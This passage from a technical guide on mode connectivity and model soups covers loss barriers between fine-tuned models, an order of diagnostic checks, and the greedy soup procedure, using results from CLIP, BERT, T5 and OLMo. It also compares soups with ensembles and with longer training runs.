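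Lubana and colleagues think such cases are mostly theoretical, because training tends to use all equally simple attributes at once. In this example, gradient descent from zero weights would find the average, not A or B. But two models fine-tuned on different data could learn to use different attributes, and connected models can differ substantially in practice. HANS scores in the larger MNLI cluster had a standard deviation of 11 points, so models one standard deviation below and above the average would score about 19% and 41%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overlooks this spread when it treats sorting these models by HANS score as essentially the same as sorting them by connectivity.

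Some recent work relies on the false converse. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) compares methods for removing particular information from a language model. It cites Lubana and colleagues for the finding that linearly connected models share internal mechanisms, and infers from smooth paths that several methods handle the removed information in similar ways. That may well be true, but smooth paths alone can't establish it. The paper also finds that most of these models are not smoothly connected to one retrained from scratch. Treating this as evidence of different mechanisms would be closer to the original conjecture, but would still require ruling out other causes of a barrier.

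A curved low-loss path is even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Juneja and colleagues easily found curves of nearly constant MNLI loss between models from different clusters, but the loss on the word-overlap test rose along those curves. Lubana and colleagues also found low-loss curves between networks that used the box and networks that didn't, and the models along the curve responded differently when the box moved.

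### An order for the checks

When a barrier appears between two accurate models, start with the causes that are cheapest to rule out:

1. Check the evaluation. Make sure that the code reproduces both endpoints, that any batch-normalisation statistics are fresh, and that the loss and the error agree, which they didn't for some of the mixtures that Hepburn and colleagues tested.
2. Check the output heads. If the two runs began with different random heads, fine-tune another pair from one shared head. A quicker test is to average only the encoders, freeze the result and train a new head on it. If accuracy recovers, the averaged features are still useful and the heads may have caused much of the barrier.
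3. Try aligning the neurons. For two copies of one pretrained model, the method will often leave them where they are. A mixture-of-experts model may also need its experts matched, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* proposes algorithms for this. If alignment removes the barrier, the original barrier says nothing about whether the models behave differently.
4. Test the learning rate. Train several new pairs at a lower rate, or with a longer warm-up, until they reach a similar training loss. In ResNets that Kwok and colleagues trained from random weights, increasing the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made copies less likely to separate, as did a batch four times as large. If the barriers remain when both models have the same low rate, look for differences between seeds.
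5. Compare the models on shifted data. Change one attribute of the input at a time, as with the boxes, or use an existing diagnostic set such as HANS. Include some pairs that have no barrier, to see how much connected models differ on the same test.

The last check is worth doing whatever the results of the earlier ones, because it is the only one that measures how the models behave on unusual inputs. If the disconnected models differ much more than the connected ones on these inputs, the barrier probably reflects a real difference in strategy. Otherwise, it is safest to conclude only that these particular tests showed no difference. A model disconnected from all the others is also worth testing before discarding it, since the isolated CoLA model was the best of its group on unfamiliar sentences.

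A few seeds may not be enough to find a second cluster. On MNLI, 12 of the 100 runs were in the smaller cluster. If another task had the same proportions, five runs would all fall in the larger cluster about 53% of the time, and ten runs about 28% of the time. If outliers were as rare as they were on CoLA, five runs would miss them about 90% of the time.

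## How to decide whether to average fine-tuned models

If several models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on the same task, it is nearly always worth averaging them and testing the result. Averaging needs no further training, and the averaged model, called a model soup, runs as fast as a single model. It should replace the best single model only if it does better on validation data. A flat line or a positive midpoint gain does not guarantee that it will.

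### Uniform and greedy soups

A uniform soup is the plain average of all k models:

θ_soup = (θ1 + θ2 + … + θk)/k.

One bad model can ruin it, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend a greedy soup, which adds models one at a time:

1. Measure every model's accuracy on validation data and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model on the list with all the models already in the soup, giving each the same weight.
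4. Keep the new model if the soup's validation accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list ends.

This takes 2k − 1 evaluations. The soup can't do worse than the best single model on the validation data, because it starts as that model and changes only when validation performance doesn't drop. It can still do worse than that model on test data.

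We can run the procedure by hand on the one-weight loss from earlier, f(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, using loss in place of accuracy. Models A, B and C were trained at moderate learning rates and ended near the minimum at w = 1. Model D was trained at too high a rate and ended near the other minimum, at w = −1.

| Model | Weight | Own loss | Weight of the soup with this model | Loss of that soup | Decision |
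|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 0.011 | Start |
| B | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.95 | 0.002 | Keep |
| C | 1.2 | 0.048 | 1.033 | 0.001 | Keep |
| D | −1.3 | 0.119 | 0.45 | 0.159 | Leave out |

The greedy soup of A, B and C has about a tenth of A's loss. The uniform soup of all four models has a loss of 0.159, which is higher than the loss of any model in it. The jump in loss from adding D is enough to exclude it, so the procedure doesn't require D's learning rate.

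The order of testing matters. If C had come before B, the soup would have been at 1.15 with a loss of 0.026, and C would have failed the test. The problem is worse if the outlier is the best single model. If D were at −1.05, its loss would be only 0.003, so the soup would start with D, and A, B and C would then fail the test. In practice, models trained at very high learning rates are usually less accurate and come late in the list.

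### Results for CLIP, BERT and T5

The best-known results date from 2022 and use the 72 copies of CLIP from the random search described earlier. The greedy soup kept five of them. The last column is the mean accuracy on the five altered versions of ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet | Altered test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |
| Ensemble of all the models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
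| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Greedy soup, models in random order | 80.79% | 51.30% |
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |

The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet, but 3.6 points better on the altered sets, so the better choice depends on the data the model will be used on. The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the altered sets, so choosing a single model by its ImageNet accuracy may not pick the one that does better on altered data.

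Wortsman and colleagues saw uniform soups beat the best single model only when every model in the soup was accurate. One such soup averaged 12 copies of ALIGN, another model pretrained on pictures and captions, that were fine-tuned at learning rates no higher than 2·10⁻⁵. Their greedy soup averaged 14 of 58 fine-tuned copies of ViT-G, a very large vision transformer, and reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the single model that did best on the validation data.

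The gains were smaller for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is smaller and less varied than CLIP's training set. They were also smaller for text. The text experiments used five BERT and T5 models and four language tasks, with 32 fine-tuning runs for each of the 20 combinations. Greedy soups beat the best single model in 10 combinations and tied in the rest. Some of the gains were tiny. BERT-base improved by 0.7 points on RTE, which amounts to two more correct answers on the 277 validation examples.

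Uniform soups never beat the best single text model, and some scored far lower. On CoLA, BERT-base's uniform soup scored 0, while its best single model scored 59.1. Mismatched output heads can't explain this, because each task was rephrased so that the models needed no new head. A more likely cause is the hyperparameter search, which included learning rates up to 10⁻³.

Many language models use the same weight matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Code that averages weights in place can process this shared matrix twice and corrupt the result.

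Averaging models that already exist takes almost no compute. If averaging would require training extra models, the fair comparison is with one longer training run. At a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵, the average of three CLIP models fine-tuned with different augmentation was 80.24% accurate, while one model with mixed augmentation and three times the training reached 78.38%. At 10⁻⁵ the gap was smaller, with 80.08% for the average and 79.59% for the single model.

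### Comparing a soup with an ensemble

An ensemble of k models usually beats each of them, but every prediction takes k times as much computation. A soup whose outputs are close to the ensemble's gets most of that benefit at the price of one model. The formula introduced with the CLIP sweeps estimates the difference in loss between the two. For the midpoint of two models it becomes

L_soup − L_ens ≈ ⅛(V − C).

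C is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α, which is the curvature of the loss along the path. V is the disagreement between the endpoints, weighted by the soup's uncertainty.

The derivation starts with the output scores f. The ensemble's scores minus the soup's are exactly

f_ens − f_soup = ½ ∫ min(s, 1 − s) · f″(s) ds, with s running from 0 to 1,

where f″ is the bend in the scores along the path. If the bend is the same everywhere, the integral gives ⅛f″. A small change in the scores changes the loss by the gradient times that change, so L_soup − L_ens ≈ −⅛∇ℓᵀf″. The section on why solutions stay connected split the curvature of the loss into two parts, one of which is ∇ℓᵀf″. For cross-entropy, the other part is the variance of the scores' slope across classes, using the soup's predicted probabilities as weights. Replacing the slope with the difference between the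 endpoints' scores gives V, and subtracting V from C leaves ∇ℓᵀf″. (This leaves out the full formula's rescaling of the scores, without which the predictions were much poorer.)

Suppose there are two classes, and the first class's score minus the second's differs by 2 between the endpoints. If the soup gives the first class a probability p, then V = p(1 − p) · 2², which is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.04 at p = 0.99. The same disagreement therefore counts about 25 times as much on an image where the soup is undecided as on one where it is 99% confident.

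If C averages 0.4 over the test images and V averages 0.1, the soup's loss is about 0.04 below the ensemble's. If V averages 0.6 instead, the soup's loss is 0.025 above the ensemble's. When the scores are exactly linear along the path, the soup and the ensemble are the same function, so C and V are equal. Upward curvature (C) therefore favours the soup only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement (V).

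At high learning rates the models are far apart, which makes every step of the derivation less accurate. Doubling the distance between two models roughly quadruples the bend in the scores and multiplies the change in that bend along the path by eight, so the bend at the midpoint is a poor guide to the rest of the path. The soup's scores can also be so far from the ensemble's that a gradient no longer predicts the difference in loss. In the CLIP sweeps this happened at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, though Wortsman and colleagues note that greedy soups often left those models out.

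The formula is better for understanding soups than for choosing them. Computing C requires running networks on the path, and it is just as easy to measure the soup and the ensemble directly.

Soups also lack the better calibration of ensembles. With 20 CLIP models that differed only in their seed, ensembling made confidence match accuracy better than in a single model, but averaging the weights didn't. Anyone who relies on the predicted probabilities should recalibrate the soup on validation data.

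### Averaging more than two models

Averaging three models can produce a useless model even if every pair of them is linearly connected. For example, the loss of a mixture aθ1 + bθ2 + cθ3 could be 27abc, where a, b and c are at least zero and add up to 1. On the line between any two models, the third has a weight of zero, so the loss is zero. At the average of all three, a, b and c are each ⅓, so the loss is 1.

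This can't happen if the loss is exactly quadratic, because the pairs then determine everything. If averaging two models lowers the loss by g on average, compared with the mean of the pair, then averaging k models lowers it by

2g(k − 1)/k

compared with the mean of all k. With g = 0.03, three models should gain 0.04 and ten should gain 0.054. The limit is 2g, so most of the benefit comes from the first few models. A soup that falls well short of this prediction has a problem that the pairwise tests missed.

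Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Trajectory Soup*, which studies language models, that well-behaved paths between pairs of models don't establish that the whole region between the models is well behaved. Testing the average directly is more relevant than testing pairs, and it takes less compute because ten models have 45 pairs but only one average. If the average does badly, leaving out one model at a time takes ten more evaluations and often identifies the model responsible.

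### Reading the result

| Result on validation data | What to do |
|---|---|
| The uniform soup beats the best single model | Use it, or see whether a greedy soup is better still |
| The soup and the best model are about equal | Use the soup if the models differ only in their seed, since the best seed may just be lucky |
| The soup is better than the models' mean but worse than the best | Build a greedy soup |
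| The soup is worse than the models' mean | Leave out the highest learning rates and look for a barrier |
| The ensemble is much better than any soup | Use the ensemble if its extra computation is affordable |

Only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show whether a difference in accuracy is real. For example, if the soup corrects 300 of the best model's mistakes on 10,000 images but makes 250 new ones, it gains 50 images, or half a percentage point. If the two models were equally accurate, the difference would have a standard deviation of about √550, or 23 images, so a gain of 50 is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the soup is better.

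### Averaging in current language models

Language model developers often average models at the end of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller amount of high-quality data. They start several training runs from one checkpoint and average the resulting weights.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, tested averaging on six data mixtures. For each mixture, the average of three runs with different data orders performed at least as well as the best of the three. The released 7-billion-parameter model is an average of three runs. The two larger models each average four runs, one of which used three times as much data as the others.

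Averaging gave mixed results for its successor. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), averaging two runs with different seeds improved the 32-billion-weight model's mathematics score by 2.9 points over one run and 1.6 over the other. The gain was nearly a point on science and technology questions, and 0.4 on a group of question-answering tasks. Early tests on the 7-billion-weight model showed no similar gain, so it comes from a single run. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, nevertheless averaged two runs of a 7-billion-weight model with a different architecture, each trained on a different sample of 100 billion tokens.

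*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a uniform soup of three runs that differed in both seed and learning-rate settings. The soup beat each run on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It scored 80.2% when reasoning before answering, compared with 59.2% for the checkpoint the runs started from, but that difference also includes the effect of training on another 6 billion tokens.

Other recent soups gained almost nothing. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four fine-tuned copies of a model that ranks search results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the soup beat the four runs' mean by 0.001 on one group of tests and 0.003 on another, about the size of the variation between runs. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested all 11 soups of two, three or four seeds of a text model that makes decisions in a single pass, and found no measurable improvement. Its test had only 743 items, so it couldn't have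 detected a gain much below one percentage point. A soup of two seeds gave a different answer from each of its members on 5.2% of decisions, so a soup can behave differently even if its accuracy is unchanged.

The published gains therefore range from zero to a few points. The larger gains come from mid-training on billions of tokens and the smallest from repeated fine-tuning with one recipe, but the models and tests differ too much to conclude that the type of training explains the difference.

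Most of these reports support averaging with benchmark scores and don't give an error barrier. Huang and colleagues did measure loss along the path between models. They branched five runs from one checkpoint of a language model with 7.9 billion weights, of which it uses 1.3 billion for each token. They kept a branch only if its training loss was within 1% of the baseline's, and all five passed. They first averaged checkpoints within each branch, then tested a grid of mixtures between two branches. The best mixture had a lower validation loss than either endpoint. They report only that best value, so the result shows a gain from mixing but not how far the loss rises, if at all, elsewhere on the line.

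Four branches used a learning rate of 3.39·10⁻⁴ and the fifth used 2.40·10⁻⁴. These rates can't be compared with the safe range for CLIP, which is far lower, because the optimiser was Muon. The lower-rate branch also used half the batch size, which raised the ratio of rate to batch size by about 40%, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a lower rate. Four of the five branches held the rate constant after a warm-up. In the OLMo 2 runs, the rate instead fell linearly to zero during mid-training, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reproduces the 1-billion-weight version. Both kinds of schedule have produced useful soups.

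Huang and colleagues also compared soups with a single long run. These are average scores over 41 benchmarks, using three of the branches:

| Method | Three runs share the training of one | Three full-length runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the final checkpoints | 68.43 | 68.67 |
| Average of the best checkpoints from each run | 68.72 | 68.96 |

The best single full-length run scored 68.55 after its checkpoints were averaged. With equal training, a plain soup of final checkpoints scored slightly lower than that run, while the more careful soup scored slightly higher and kept most of its lead after further fine-tuning. Using all five branches raised the best score to 69.08. These differences are small, and the team notes that the scores used to select checkpoints weren't fully independent of the scores it reports.

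Averaging helped more when the two branches had moved in more different directions. The correlation between the gain and the cosine of the angle between those directions was −0.80, which agrees with the CLIP results. The pairs aren't independent measurements because they share branches, but the angle is a sensible way to choose between runs that perform equally well.

Averaging fails when the models have too little training in common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that soups of separately pretrained language models scored close to random guessing, while soups from continued pretraining did slightly better than ensembles. *Task Vector Descent* found that the path from a language model to a fine-tuned copy stayed well behaved even after long training on mathematics. Severe barriers separated the Qwen2.5 base models from their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, which had far more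 additional training. The branches in Huang and colleagues' work were trained on 600 billion tokens each, but that is only 2% of the 30 trillion tokens the model had seen before they split.

Adapters, which are small trainable modules inside a frozen model, should start from the same weights in every run if they will be averaged. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of T5 models on two language tasks. Fully fine-tuned pairs were well connected even when the two copies trained on separate halves of the data, but pairs of adapters with different random starting weights had a large drop in performance between them.

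### Models fine-tuned on different tasks

Averaging models fine-tuned for the same task mostly cancels unnecessary differences between them. When the tasks differ, each model's displacement contains a skill that the others lack, and averaging ten models leaves only a tenth of each displacement. Adding the displacements in full avoids this, but it also greatly reduced accuracy in the eight-task CLIP experiment described earlier. Song and Zheng survey methods designed to do better, such as TIES-Merging, which reduces conflicts between the weight changes for different tasks.

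Averaging models fine-tuned on different tasks can improve accuracy on a new task. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of CLIP and six copies fine-tuned on different image datasets, all with frozen output heads built from the class names. The averaged model was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than CLIP on CIFAR-100, which none of the copies had trained on. Accuracy on a new task doesn't show how well a merged model does on the original tasks, so it needs to be compared on each one with the model fine-tuned for that task.
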